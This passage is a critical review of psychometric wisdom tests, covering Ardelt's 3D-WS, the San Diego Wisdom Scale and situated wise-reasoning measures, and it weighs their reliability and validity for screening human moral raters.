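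### The three dimensions in other countries

If Ardelt's theory is right, her cognitive items should correlate with one another in any population, and so should her reflective items and her affective items. García-Campayo and colleagues tested this with 624 people in Spain, who answered a translated version online. Of the 1,737 people who agreed to take part, 937 did not complete all the items, so the sample consists of unusually persistent volunteers, four in five of whom had been to university. The structure was weak even in this favorable sample. In an exploratory factor analysis of half the participants, the researchers found three factors, but only 20 of the 39 items loaded on the factor for their own dimension. They suspect this is because Ardelt took the items from so many different questionnaires.

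In *A Polish adaptation of Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale (3D-WS)*, Steuden, Brudek and Izdebski (2016) kept all 39 items but sorted them into four dimensions: cognitive, affective, self-awareness and empathic. With 475 participants, they obtained an alpha of .83 for the whole scale and .64 to .77 for the subscales. They consider these results comparable to the original ones, which is fair for reliability, but finding four dimensions is not strong support for a three-dimensional theory. A Korean version, which added items on modesty and unobtrusiveness, had three dimensions, but different ones: cognitive flexibility, viewpoint relativism and empathic modesty.

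Allouani, Zenjari and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 404 Moroccan adults, nearly all with a university degree, for *Validation of the Moroccan Three-dimensional Wisdom Scale (3D-WS)*. They used only 100 people's answers to select items, which is few for a 39-item scale, and kept 15 items, five per dimension. The three-dimensional model fitted the other 304 people's answers acceptably, though the researchers had to let the errors of three pairs of items correlate to improve the fit. Some reversed items were hard to understand in Moroccan Arabic, and the researchers attribute inconsistent answers to confusion over the reversed wording.

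Allouani and colleagues' account of what the scale measures in Morocco is doubtful. One of the retained items divides most people into the honest and the cheaters, and they interpret it as a practical rule for judging others quickly, which they see as part of local wisdom. But factor analysis shows only which answers go together. An item can be retained because the people who reject it also reject the other items, so the retention of this one is no evidence that Moroccans agree with it. Under Ardelt's scoring, agreeing with it would lower a person's score. The Moroccan cognitive subscale also includes an item about getting along with all kinds of people, which belongs to Ardelt's affective dimension.

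A general wisdom factor behind all three dimensions could justify a single total score even if the dimensions are unstable. In Ardelt's original data, such a factor had loadings of about .84 for the reflective dimension, .60 for the affective and .51 for the cognitive. Multiplying these in pairs gives correlations of .50, .43 and .31, all within the ranges she observed. This agreement does not test the theory, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations.

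The later studies used a stricter method, the bifactor model, in which every item can load directly on the general factor. For a 12-item form in Spain, the general factor accounted for 53% of the items' shared variance, well below the 70% that García-Campayo and colleagues require before treating a scale as measuring essentially one thing. Allouani and colleagues report 62% in Morocco and call the general factor strong. They also attribute 79% of the variance in total scores to it, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. The items load on their own dimensions at .57 on average, and the dimensions correlate at only .30 to .46. Given those figures, the general factor should explain between 50% and 60% of the variance in total scores.

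### Shorter versions

The 39-item scale takes only a few minutes, but researchers who use many questionnaires at once often want a shorter one. In 2017 Thomas and colleagues produced a 12-item version with four items for each dimension, and reported adequate psychometric properties for it. García-Campayo and colleagues tested these 12 items in Spain and judged the version not even minimally acceptable. Their statistical test indicated a single factor, and when they forced a three-factor solution, only seven of the 12 items loaded on the intended factor.

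They then built a different 12-item version from the four items that had performed best for each dimension. Choosing the best items after seeing the data will make almost any scale look good, so they checked the choice on the other half of their sample, where the three dimensions fitted well. Both halves came from the same online survey, however, and the new version still needs testing on other people. The affective dimension remained the weakest, as it was in Austria and Morocco:

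| Version | Items | Reflective alpha | Cognitive alpha | Affective alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, full scale | 39 | .77 | .74 | .61 |
| Spain, new short version | 12 | .82 | .78 | .60 |
| Morocco | 15 | .78 | .66 | .57 |

The low affective alphas in Spain and Morocco are partly due to the small number of items. But each version has about as many affective items as reflective ones, so the number of items can't explain why the affective dimension is always less reliable than the reflective one.

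The short Spanish scores correlated at .82 to .88 with the full-scale scores for the same dimensions. These figures are too high because the short version's items are also part of the full scale, so the same answers and errors enter both scores. After correction for this overlap, the correlations fell to .67–.72 for the reflective and cognitive dimensions and .52–.55 for the affective dimension. A developer who replaced the full scale with the short one would therefore admit a partly different group of people. A developer hiring in several countries would also have trouble comparing applicants, because a 4.0 in Spain and a 4.0 in Morocco would come from different items, and nothing in these studies shows that the two applicants are equally wise.

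## The San Diego Wisdom Scale

Dilip Jeste, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues introduced the San Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE) in 2017. In Evidence-Based Wisdom's *EBW Dispatches*, he objects that most wisdom tests follow their creators' view of wisdom, as Ardelt's does. His team looked instead for components that other people already agreed on.

### From definitions to 24 items

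The team drew on definitions of wisdom in empirical research since the 1970s, a survey of experts, and the idea of wisdom in the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. *Is spirituality a component of wisdom?* (Jeste, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) describes the survey, in which 30 international experts considered 53 statements. The experts distinguished wisdom from intelligence on 46 of the statements and from spirituality on 31.

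This agreement shows how researchers use the word "wisdom", but they could all be overlooking the same thing. The review and the survey are also not fully independent, because the experts had probably read many of the definitions and written some of them.

UC San Diego's *Researchers Develop New Tool to Assess Individual's Level of Wisdom* lists the six domains the team wanted to measure: pro-social attitudes and behaviors, social decision-making and practical knowledge of life, emotional regulation, self-understanding, tolerance of diverse values, and the ability to deal with uncertainty and ambiguity. The finished scale has six subscales of four items each, but two subscales differ from this list. The researchers named one "social advising" because its items covered only part of the social decision-making domain. The other is decisiveness, which replaces the ability to deal with uncertainty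 and ambiguity.

People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers average the ratings after reversing the unwise statements. Thomas, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *Abbreviated San Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE-7) and Jeste-Thomas Wisdom Index (JTWI)*, print all the items, including these:

| Subscale | Sample statement | Wise answer |
|---|---|---|
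| Pro-social behaviors | "I treat others the way I would like to be treated" | Agree |
| Emotional regulation | "I remain calm under pressure" | Agree |
| Self-reflection | "I avoid self-reflection" | Disagree |
| Tolerance for divergent values | "I enjoy being exposed to diverse viewpoints" | Agree |
| Decisiveness | "I tend to postpone making major decisions as long as I can" | Disagree |
| Social advising | "Others say I give good advice" | Agree |

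Ten of the 24 items are reverse-scored, a much better balance than in the 3D-WS. Someone who mildly disagreed with every item would average 2.83, and someone who mildly agreed with every item would average 3.17. Both scores are well below the average of about 3.9 among San Diego adults.

The item closest to a moral rater's work is about whether people are okay with others having different morals and values. Thomas and colleagues estimated how well each item separates people who are high on its subscale from those who are low, and this item did worst. The wording may partly explain this, because a tolerant person can still object to a moral code that permits cruelty.

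### Evidence from San Diego and from crowdworkers

*A new scale for assessing wisdom based on common domains* reports the first validation of the questionnaire, in 524 adults aged 25 to 104. Factor analyses supported the planned model, in which the items load on six factors that in turn load on one general wisdom factor. *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)* gives the alpha from this study as .72. That is acceptable for research, but it leaves a typical error of about 0.53 standard deviations in one person's score.

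The participants also took the 12-item 3D-WS, which later did badly in Spain, and the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale (SAWS), a 40-item questionnaire about life experience, reflection, openness, emotional regulation and humor. Thomas and colleagues report that total scores on the three tests share less than 25% of their variance, so the correlations are below .50. They conclude that the scores are not interchangeable.

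Correlations with well-being and emotional distress were small, and the researchers took this as a sign that the SD-WISE is "not just a global measure of mental state". Jeste and colleagues later gave the scale to 1,786 American crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the total score correlated at .62 with resilience, .54 with happiness and −.49 with depression. The emotional regulation subscale correlated more strongly with resilience (.65) than with any other part of the wisdom scale. By the same reasoning, these larger correlations count against the scale, because a high score may reflect a cheerful temperament more than wisdom, as with the 3D-WS.

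The six-factor model also fitted these people less well. Jeste and colleagues report the comparative fit index,

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀),

where χ² measures how far the model is from the data, df is its degrees of freedom, and the subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which no items correlate. Values above .90 are usually considered adequate. In the half of the sample where the researchers first fitted the model, the CFI was .858. They then added a factor for the reversed wording, which raised it to .912 and removed more than a third of the misfit (χ² − df fell from 1,006 to 636). How people respond to negative statements therefore affects the answers a good deal, and the researchers suspect that Mechanical Turk exaggerates this effect. That matters for a wisdom screen, because crowdworkers are closer to the likely applicants than a random sample of San Diego residents, whose mean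 age was 58.

Most of the published evidence on the factor structure comes from people who helped build the scale. Dewangan, Pathak and colleagues translated a later 28-item version into Hindi and tested it on samples of 241 and 608 people in *Psychometric validation of Indian adaptation of the San-Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE-28)*. They recovered all seven of its factors and found excellent reliability. This is encouraging, given how often Ardelt's dimensions changed in translation, but the co-authors include Jeste and Michael Thomas, who was first author on the original validation.

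Jeste conceded to Evidence-Based Wisdom that some unwise people would probably rate themselves as wise, and some wise people as unwise. He defended the scale by citing its correlations with education, well-being and the other two questionnaires, and he doubted that anyone would soon develop a valid objective measure. But people who overrate themselves on one questionnaire are likely to do so on another, so correlations between questionnaires can't show that the self-ratings are accurate.

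### What the brain model adds

The SD-WISE differs from other wisdom tests mainly in its proposed basis in the brain, a model the team calls "putative". UC San Diego's description links pro-social behavior to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and control. It links the other domains to various parts of the same region, to the limbic system and amygdala, which are involved in emotion, and to chemical messengers. In that description, Jeste says distinct regions govern the different components, but he told Evidence-Based Wisdom that all the components seem to share a common circuit. The first claim would fit a view of wisdom as six separate abilities, and the second a view of it as a single trait.

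The neurobiological model doesn't affect the score. A person who strongly agrees that she stays calm under pressure gets 5 points regardless of her amygdala activity, and nobody's score would change if neuroscientists assigned every component to a different brain region. The model may have made the researchers more confident in their list of components, but they would have arrived at much the same list from the literature review and the experts alone.

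Few studies have compared SD-WISE scores with brain activity. *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising* mentions one functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) study and one electroencephalography (EEG) study. In the fMRI study, *Individual differences in level of wisdom are associated with brain activation*, 41 adults did a moral decision-making task. With so few people, even a correlation of .40 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .1 to .6. In the EEG study, scores were related to activity in two brain areas while people looked at happy faces.

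Larger studies might confirm these associations, but they would still only show that people who describe themselves as wise have somewhat different brain activity. Calm and anxious people presumably differ in brain activity too. Thomas and colleagues also cite a study in which people with higher wisdom scores had more diverse gut bacteria. Such diversity is a marker of good health, which seems a likelier explanation than wisdom. To use brain data as evidence of validity, researchers would first need a criterion for wisdom, which they also lack for the questionnaire.

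### The dispute over spirituality

The 24 items contain nothing about spirituality, though it is part of wisdom in many religious traditions. Jeste and colleagues used the Mechanical Turk survey to find out whether it belongs. They reviewed 131 items from six questionnaires, narrowed them to 14, and chose four. Two are about drawing inner strength from spiritual belief and feeling that everyone is connected on a higher level. The other two are reverse-scored denials that the soul exists after death and that life has an overall purpose. The score for all 28 items is called the Jeste-Thomas Wisdom Index.

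The researchers expected spirituality to load strongly on the general wisdom factor, but it had the weakest loading of the seven subscales, and adding it lowered the scale's alpha from .77 to .74. It correlated at only .29 with the total score, compared with .54 to .76 for the others. This comparison makes spirituality look weaker than it is relative to the others, because each of them is part of the total, while the .29 seems to come from a total without the spirituality items (with them, it would be about .49). Correlations between each original subscale and the sum of the other five, calculated from the published correlations, range from .38 for self-reflection to .64 for pro-social behaviors. Spirituality is still lowest, but not far below self-reflection, which hardly anyone would remove from a wisdom test.

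The statistics therefore don't settle whether spirituality is a component of wisdom, and the arguments about content are stronger. Jeste and colleagues note that only five of 23 published definitions of wisdom include spirituality, while 21 include pro-social attitudes. Their expert panel considered a sense of a higher power characteristic of spirituality rather than wisdom. In favor of including spirituality, they cite religious scriptures and its association with good mental health, which might help the scale predict well-being. The second reason is weak, because a happy marriage might also predict well-being without being a component of wisdom.

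The spirituality items also make a person's wisdom score depend on metaphysical beliefs. Suppose two people both average 4.0 on the original 24 items. If one is a firm believer who gets 5 points on each spirituality item, that person will score 4.14 on the 28-item scale, while a firm unbeliever who gets 1 point on each will score 3.57. This gap of 0.57 reflects no difference in judgment, yet it is larger than the standard deviation of the 24-item score in San Diego, which was about 0.44.

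In 2021 the team left other researchers to decide whether to include spirituality. In 2022, Thomas and colleagues described wisdom as a trait with seven components, including spirituality. *Women and Men Differ in Relative Strengths in Wisdom Profiles*, which several of the same researchers published that year, still says there is less consensus on spirituality than on the other six.

The choice of version may also affect comparisons between groups. *Declining Health and Sense of Mastery Can Explain the Inverse Relation* (2026) reports that older people scored lower on the 24-item scale in the first validation but higher on the 28-item scale in the younger Mechanical Turk sample. The added spirituality items can't fully explain this difference, because the original items for pro-social behaviors and decisiveness also correlated with age among the crowdworkers, at .25 and .21, compared with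 .27 for spirituality.

### Seven items and their agreement with the other 21

For the shortest version, Thomas and colleagues took one item from each of the seven subscales. They tested all 16,384 (4⁷) possible combinations and chose the one that best fitted a single factor. Its CFI was .92, but another fit index was .88, slightly below the usual threshold. The best of so many combinations will fit partly by luck, and the researchers recommend checking the result in new samples.

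Reversed wording may also have influenced the choice of items. The five best sets all contained the same four reversed items, and the team had already found that reversed items correlate with one another because of their wording. A search for items that seem to measure one thing would therefore favor reversed items.

The seven-item score has a reliability of .74 by McDonald's omega, a coefficient like alpha that allows the items to differ in how strongly they reflect the factor. The score correlates at .92 with the 28-item score. In *Can Seven Questions Determine How Wise You Are?*, UC San Diego describes the short version as having "high validity", and Jeste says that shorter doesn't mean less valid.

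The .92 is weak evidence even that the short form can replace the long one. As with the short Spanish 3D-WS, the two scores share answers and errors. The reliability of the long form was .84. If people took two separate tests with reliabilities of .84 and .74, the highest correlation one could expect would be

√(.84 × .74) ≈ .79,

and that only if the tests measured exactly the same quality. The overlap must account for the difference between .79 and .92.

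Even if the two versions shared no items, a high correlation would only show that they measure the same thing. If a psychologist wrote 28 boastful statements, called them a wisdom scale, and selected seven for a short form, the two scores would correlate very highly because conceited people would score high on both. Evidence that the SD-WISE measures wisdom has to come from outside the scale. The short form's correlations with resilience, happiness and depression are similar to the long form's, but slightly weaker.

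### Decisiveness and uncertainty

The team set out to measure how well people deal with uncertainty, but none of the 24 items covers whether they notice or accept it. Only one item mentions being uncertain, and it lowers the score of people who would rather have someone else decide when they are. The other decisiveness items concern having trouble with decisions, making them in good time, and postponing them.

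There is a reasonable case for the decisiveness items. People often have to decide before they have all the facts, and an adviser who sees every side of a question but never answers it is not much use. On this view, decisiveness is part of accepting uncertainty, because a wise person knows that she may be wrong and acts anyway. Ardelt's scale also has an item that counts hesitation over important decisions as unwise.

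But the items can't distinguish this person from someone who decides quickly because he has no doubts. Both will deny having trouble with decisions, and the second may deny it more firmly. The subscale seems more closely related to a lack of worry than to open-mindedness. Among the crowdworkers, decisiveness correlated at only .18 with tolerance for divergent values and .19 with self-reflection, but at .61 with emotional regulation and −.49 with anxiety.

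Other approaches give uncertainty a more central place. *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving* describes the MORE Life Experience Model, in which managing uncertainty is one of the resources that help people gain wisdom from difficult experiences. Managing uncertainty is also one of the five criteria in the BWP, so an applicant who says she can't advise the 14-year-old girl before learning more may earn credit. On the SD-WISE, the same applicant might lose points on social advising for admitting that she often doesn't know what to tell people who ask for advice.

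If two people differ by 3 points on each decisiveness item and score the same on the rest, their 24-item scores will differ by half a point, which is more than a standard deviation. *Women and Men Differ in Relative Strengths in Wisdom Profiles* reports that men averaged 3.83 on decisiveness and women 3.61, although their total scores were equal.

The seven-item version makes the problem worse. The answers that best indicate a high score on its general factor come from people who deny that they avoid situations where their help is needed, don't know what advice to give, or put off major decisions. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the item on putting off decisions is almost twice as informative about this factor as the one on enjoying diverse viewpoints. A moral rater would get little credit on these seven items for wanting to hear Rosa's side before judging her.

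## Situated wise-reasoning tests

The two questionnaires just described have people report what they are usually like. Igor Grossmann and his colleagues doubt that this works for wisdom, because the same person may reason wisely in one conflict and badly in the next. Their tests measure how someone reasons about one particular conflict.

In *Wise reasoning*, Oakes, Brienza and colleagues explain the idea with a letter to an advice columnist. A woman's husband shows their guests political news clips and lectures them about politics. He refuses to stop, so she leaves the room when he begins. Psychologists call a problem like hers ill-structured because some of the facts are missing, values compete, and it isn't clear what would count as a solution. Skill in formal logic won't help her much. According to Oakes and colleagues, she would reason wisely if she admitted that she doesn't know her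 husband's motives, recognized that he may not always behave this way, considered how the guests see it, and looked for an arrangement that suits everyone. Reasoning this way could still lead her to different decisions, such as proposing an hour without politics or letting the guests look after themselves.

Oakes and colleagues point out that when people rate their own wisdom on a general questionnaire, nobody knows which situations they have in mind. They may think of typical situations or just the most memorable ones. According to *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior* (Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues, 2026), an accurate answer would require a person to recall every relevant occasion, judge their own behavior on each, and combine the judgments into one rating. People can't remember all this, so they probably rely on what seems socially appropriate.

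### Coded answers about conflicts

The older situated test is a performance measure in which participants hear or read about a conflict between people or groups, then say what they think will happen next, why, and what should be done. Coders score the answers for intellectual humility (recognizing the limits of one's knowledge), recognition of uncertainty and change, attention to other people's perspectives, search for compromise, and concern for resolving the conflict.

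Suppose that two families are quarreling over a shared driveway, and a participant gives this invented answer:

> "I don't know what the deeds say, so I can't tell who's in the right. It may blow over when the older couple moves. Until then they could take alternate days."

A coder scoring the answer from 0 (not at all) to 2 (a great deal) might give it 2 for humility, 1 for change and 2 for compromise. It would get 0 for perspectives because the speaker never considers how either family feels.

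This resembles the BWP, except that coders give no credit for factual knowledge about life. Unlike the Berlin criteria, compromise concerns what people should do as well as how they think. Compromise suits a dispute over a driveway better than some other conflicts. For example, a nurse who discovers that a colleague is falsifying medication records should not look for a solution that satisfies them both. A moral rater who strongly favors compromise might give middling labels to actions that deserve a 1.

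Researchers have written separate codebooks for different kinds of conflict, which makes scores hard to compare. Cost may now be less of an obstacle, since the language models that Stavropoulos and colleagues tested coded several of the same aspects.

### From a recalled conflict to a score

*Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* (Brienza, Kung and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS) to keep the focus on one conflict without the expense of coders. Participants first recall a disagreement they had in the past few months with a friend or someone at work. It must be a single incident, not a recurring problem. They then reconstruct it by answering questions, such as where they were, and reflecting on what they thought and felt. Memory research suggests that such concrete details make recall more accurate.

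After a reminder that their answers are anonymous, participants rate 21 statements about what they did during the situation, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The table shows the five aspects and the ratings of Lena, an invented applicant who recalled an argument with a colleague over a weekend shift.

| Aspect | Items | Example, in paraphrase | Lena's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' perspectives | 4 | Tried to see it as the other person did | 3.50 |
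| Change and multiple outcomes | 4 | Thought that things could turn out in many ways | 3.00 |
| Intellectual humility | 4 | Checked whether her own opinion might be wrong | 2.50 |
| Compromise and resolution | 5 | Looked for a way to accommodate them both | 4.20 |
| Outsider's viewpoint | 4 | Wondered what an onlooker would think | 1.75 |
| Score | 21 | | 2.99 |

The score here is the mean of the five aspects, so each counts equally. In some of their studies, Brienza and colleagues weighted the aspects statistically instead, but simple averages gave the same main results. Lena's 2.99 is close to average for one of their samples, in which 300 adults had a mean of 2.94 for one conflict and 3.01 for another.

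Lena may have good reasons for her low ratings. If her colleague had simply misread the schedule, she did not need to imagine an onlooker's opinion or many possible outcomes. A low score can therefore reflect a simple conflict as well as careless reasoning. Brienza and colleagues found that people reported wiser reasoning about conflicts with friends than about conflicts at work, and about conflicts they considered serious. Men in their North American samples also reported wiser reasoning when the other person was a woman. An applicant who happens to recall a serious falling-out with a friend therefore has an advantage over one who recalls a squabble about a shift.

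### Structure and reliability

Brienza and colleagues report on 4,463 participants in ten samples. That total counts nearly 300 people twice because they returned for a later study. About 72% of the total came from Mechanical Turk. No one answered every questionnaire, and most correlations are based on a few hundred people each.

A published correction affects how to read the factor analyses. It adds a clarifying note on model fit and further analyses to the article's supplement, but does not mention the scores or correlations discussed below.

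The researchers gave 46 statements, nine of them reversed, to 404 people with full-time jobs. The reversed statements formed their own factors because of their wording, so the researchers dropped all nine, then removed other poorly fitting statements until 21 remained. In a second sample, they added seven plausible-sounding statements unrelated to wisdom. These did not group with the wise-reasoning statements, which suggests that participants weren't just agreeing with everything.

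The team had expected seven aspects but settled on five after comparing several models in four more samples. They used the Akaike information criterion, which is lower (better) when a model fits closely and higher when it is more complex. The five-factor model had the lowest value, 1,087, compared with 1,144 for one factor and 1,410 for seven. On the comparative fit index, however, one factor did slightly better than five (.972 against .969). The table also gives the two-factor and six-factor models identical values on all six measures of fit. Models that different would hardly ever match exactly, so one of the two rows is probably a mistake.

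These results support a single total score better than they support five separate abilities. In a later sample of 300 people, about half from Britain and Ireland, all five aspects again loaded on one component. The outsider's viewpoint had the weakest loadings, from .47 to .65, while the others ranged from .74 to .87.

The alphas for the whole scale are about .90 or higher. With 21 items, an alpha of .90 requires an average correlation of .30 between items, about twice the figure for the SD-WISE. But all 21 items describe the same event, so, as with a single BWP problem, a high alpha doesn't show how Lena would reason in another argument.

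Dropping the reversed items also left only statements that describe wise reasoning, so a person who habitually picks high numbers gets a high score. Rudnev and colleagues kept two reversed statements in their six-item test of intellectual humility, which allowed them to estimate this habit separately. Estimating it improved the fit of their model among 2,567 adults in rural Honduras, where the comparative fit index rose from .912 to .977, but made little difference in the United States. Researchers can't make the same adjustment with the SWIS, although its correlations with socially desirable responding are close to zero.

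### Self-reports and coders on Crimea

In March 2014, a few days after the referendum in Crimea on joining Russia, Brienza and colleagues compared people's self-reports on the SWIS with coders' scores of their written answers. About 240 people read a summary of the conflict in Ukraine and wrote down how they thought it would unfold, why, and what should be done. They then completed the SWIS about the reasoning they had just done. Two coders who did not know the hypotheses scored the written answers, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from .71 to .79.

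The two scores were related, but only weakly. The regression coefficient was .19 with 202 people, and the published test statistic converts to a correlation of about the same size:

r = t / √(t² + df) = 2.67 / √(2.67² + 200) ≈ .19

The scores therefore share between 3% and 4% of their variance. Brienza and colleagues consider this comparable to the agreement between self-ratings and observers' ratings of other personal qualities. But the conditions were unusually favorable, because participants were reporting on reasoning from minutes earlier and the coders were reading what they had written. People normally answer the SWIS about something that happened weeks or months ago. Self-reports of intellectual humility had no significant relation to the coded scores.

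The participants' self-reports may be somewhat more accurate than the coders' ratings suggest. Someone can consider the Russian, Ukrainian and Crimean points of view and then write two sentences about sanctions, and the coders would see only those sentences. People's SWIS scores for two very different conflicts, Crimea and a personal one, correlated at .44. That is much higher than the correlation between self-reports and coders' ratings for the same conflict. Either a general habit of rating oneself high or low, or a real tendency to reason in a certain way that short written answers fail to reveal, would produce this pattern.

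The SWIS normally measures how people reason about personal conflicts, but the article includes no coding of such conflicts. Its evidence that people reasoned about them as they say they did comes from other self-reports and a few short tasks.

The Crimea version is also closer to a moral rater's work, because the participants were judging other people's conflict. The coders did not score whether participants took an outsider's viewpoint, since they were already outsiders. A moral rater is likewise an outsider to Rosa's family, so about a fifth of the SWIS score concerns adopting a viewpoint the rater already has.

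### The balance index

Several theories hold that wise people balance competing interests, so Brienza and colleagues used balance as a criterion. Participants rated how important various goals had been to them in the conflict they recalled, from 0 to 5. Some were goals of influence, such as asserting oneself, and others were goals of adjustment, such as going along with what the other person wanted. If S is the smaller of a person's two average ratings and L the larger, the index is

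balance = (S + L)/2 − |S − L|.

The first term is the average strength of the two goals, and the second subtracts the gap between them.

| Influence | Adjustment | Average | Gap | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 4.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The last row uses the average ratings in one of the studies. The researchers applied the same formula to how much people blamed themselves and the other person.

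People with higher SWIS scores had more balanced goals. When the researchers added the SWIS to three general wisdom questionnaires, it explained a further 12% of the variance in goal balance and about 2% of the variance in blame. Higher scores on two of the general questionnaires, a 12-item 3D-WS and the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, predicted less balanced goals, while scores on the third, which measures self-transcendence, were unrelated to goal balance. In the later sample of 300, SWIS scores correlated with balanced goals at .19 for one conflict and .33 for the other. A 20-item scale made from the same three questionnaires correlated at −.02 for both.

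On its face this is a clear win for the SWIS. But the index measures something narrower than its name suggests. Since L is the larger rating, the formula simplifies to

balance = 1.5 S − 0.5 L.

The average participant rates adjustment lower than influence, so one more point of adjustment raises the index by 1.5, while one more point of influence lowers it by 0.5. Scoring as balanced therefore mostly means having been willing to give way. In the researchers' supplementary analyses, people with high SWIS scores likewise put more weight on adjustment and took more responsibility for the conflict.

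Giving way and sharing the blame aren't always wise. If a waitress rates her own blame 1 and her manager's 5 for a dispute that began when he kept her tips, she gets −1 for balance, although her account may be accurate. Also, one of the three questions about the respondent's own blame is whether they could have been more "wise" in the situation. People who have just described themselves as wise on a general questionnaire will tend to say no, which usually lowers their balance score.

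The index also rises when a person gives higher ratings overall. The people in the first and third rows of the table are equally even-handed, but one scores 4 and the other 1. Someone who habitually gives high ratings will therefore tend to score well on both balance and the SWIS.

Brienza and colleagues have a partial answer to this last problem. In the sample of 300, each person described two conflicts and reported more balanced goals in the one where they also reported wiser reasoning. A fixed habit of picking high numbers would affect both conflicts equally, so it can't explain that difference. Memory might explain it, because both sets of ratings come from the same person describing the same conflict, often months later. If the quarrel ended in friendship, she may recall having been fair-minded and flexible throughout, and if it ended badly, she may recall neither. The questions also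 overlap, since saying she tried to accommodate the other party is close to saying she was willing to go along with him. Reports from the other party would be a better check, and Brienza and colleagues suggest something similar.

The correlations were smaller when the outcome was unrelated to the recalled conflict. Some participants played fishermen who shared the same waters and could either trawl for their own gain or take a sustainable catch. SWIS scores correlated at .17 with choosing the sustainable catch. In a game about leaving chips in a common pot, the correlation was .12, just short of significance. Neither choice involved real money.

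Another task resembled moral rating more closely. About 700 people read four short stories in which someone did something desirable or undesirable under extenuating circumstances, then judged how much the person's character and the circumstances had each influenced the behavior. People with higher SWIS scores were less likely to consider only character or only circumstances, but the correlation was −.11, about 1% of the variance. A developer who wanted moral raters to notice Rosa's circumstances would gain very little by selecting them by SWIS score.

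### How many conflicts a personal score needs

Developers need to know how an applicant will usually reason, and the applicant's reasoning about one conflict may not predict that well. Brienza and colleagues asked 293 earlier participants to take the SWIS again at least two years later. The first and second scores correlated at .48. The three general questionnaires had similar correlations, from .42 to .54, but only about 40 people had taken each of them twice.

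These participants could choose any conflict on each occasion, and some may have chosen similar ones. In the sample of 300, the researchers prevented this by requiring a different type of relationship the second time, so anyone who had first described a conflict with a friend had to choose a coworker, romantic partner or relative. The correlation fell to .29, although people described both conflicts in one session. Glück's group obtained nearly the same figure when coders scored interviews about life events, so the inconsistency isn't limited to self-reports.

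Some aspects varied even more between the two conflicts. The correlation was only .18 for considering the other person's perspective and .16 for seeking a compromise, so someone who listens patiently to a coworker may not do the same with a sister. Taking an outsider's viewpoint was the most consistent aspect, at .45.

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .29 means only about 38% of people in the top quarter for one conflict would be in the top quarter for the other, compared with 25% by chance. A cut-off based on one conflict would therefore admit many people who would miss it if they described a different conflict.

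Averaging several conflicts makes a score more stable. The Spearman-Brown formula is the one for standardized alpha with conflicts in place of items. If scores for any two conflicts correlate at r, solving it for k gives the number of conflicts a developer would need for a reliability of R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Wise-reasoning scores on a personal conflict and on the Crimea conflict correlate at r = .44. At that correlation, a test needs (.80 × .56) / (.44 × .20) = 5.1 conflicts to reach a reliability of .80, which means six in practice.

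| Scores compared | r | Conflicts for R = .70 | Conflicts for R = .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two freely chosen conflicts, at least two years apart | .48 | 3 | 5 |
| A personal conflict and Crimea | .44 | 3 | 6 |
| Two conflicts of different kinds, in one session | .29 | 6 | 10 |

The last row is the most relevant for moral raters, who judge families, workplaces and strangers in quick succession. Ten conflicts would be a lot to ask for, because two conflicts and the accompanying questions took a median of 20 minutes in the sample of 300, and many applicants won't have had ten recent conflicts. Brienza and colleagues suggest three conflicts of at least two kinds as a compromise. With r = .29, three conflicts give a reliability of about .55. The typical error is then two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is too large for turning down individual applicants.

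Even a reliable average might only show how consistently people flatter themselves. Averaging reduces errors that differ from one conflict to the next, but not a tendency to remember one's own behavior too kindly. That tendency would show more clearly in an average of ten conflicts than in a report of one.

### Three disagreements and intellectual humility

Rudnev and colleagues designed their test to ask the same questions about three differences of opinion that participants recalled: one of their own choice, one in which they had turned out to be right, and one in which they had turned out to be wrong. For every disagreement, participants said whether they had done each of six things, such as listening carefully to the other person, and, if so, whether they had done it somewhat or very much.

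The researchers chose this format after 30 interviews in rural Honduras. Interviewees found it easier to talk about their own experiences than about hypothetical cases, and had trouble with numerical scales. Many were uncomfortable talking about disagreements, so the team used "differences in opinion" instead. A developer who recruits moral raters in several countries could have the same difficulties with the SWIS.

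Across the American and Honduran samples, 74% to 81% of the variance in intellectual humility came from differences between one person's three situations. The remaining 19% to 26% came from stable differences between people and corresponds to the correlation between any two situations. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of .80 would require roughly 12 to 17 disagreements.

That estimate may be too high for everyday disagreements, in which humility might vary less. The researchers had people recall being right and being wrong because they expected humility to differ between the two, and it did. But their statistical model removed random error within each situation, so raw scores would be even less consistent than the percentages suggest.

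The American participants also completed the SWIS about the disagreement they had chosen freely. When both tests concerned that disagreement, humility scores correlated with all five aspects of the SWIS, from .13 for the outsider's viewpoint to .53 for considering other perspectives. The correlations did not appear when the humility score came from a different disagreement. Each score seems to describe how a person remembers behaving on one occasion, so an employer can learn little from it about how an applicant will judge a different case.

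## Whether the tests agree and whether they measure good judgment

When researchers give several of the tests to the same people, the scores agree only weakly. Tests that measured wisdom well would pick much the same people, so the four probably don't all measure it well. A developer therefore can't simply use the cheapest, and psychologists have no agreed way to find out which test is right.

### Four tests given to the same people

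In the Austrian study by Glück and colleagues, 47 wisdom nominees and 123 other adults took four wisdom tests. Three were questionnaires: the 3D-WS, the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale (SAWS) and the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory (ASTI), which treats wisdom as inner peace and a sense of being part of something larger. The fourth was the BWP, with a single problem. Only 94 participants had BWP scores, so the BWP correlations cover little more than half the sample.

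| | SAWS | ASTI | BWP |
|---|---|---|---|
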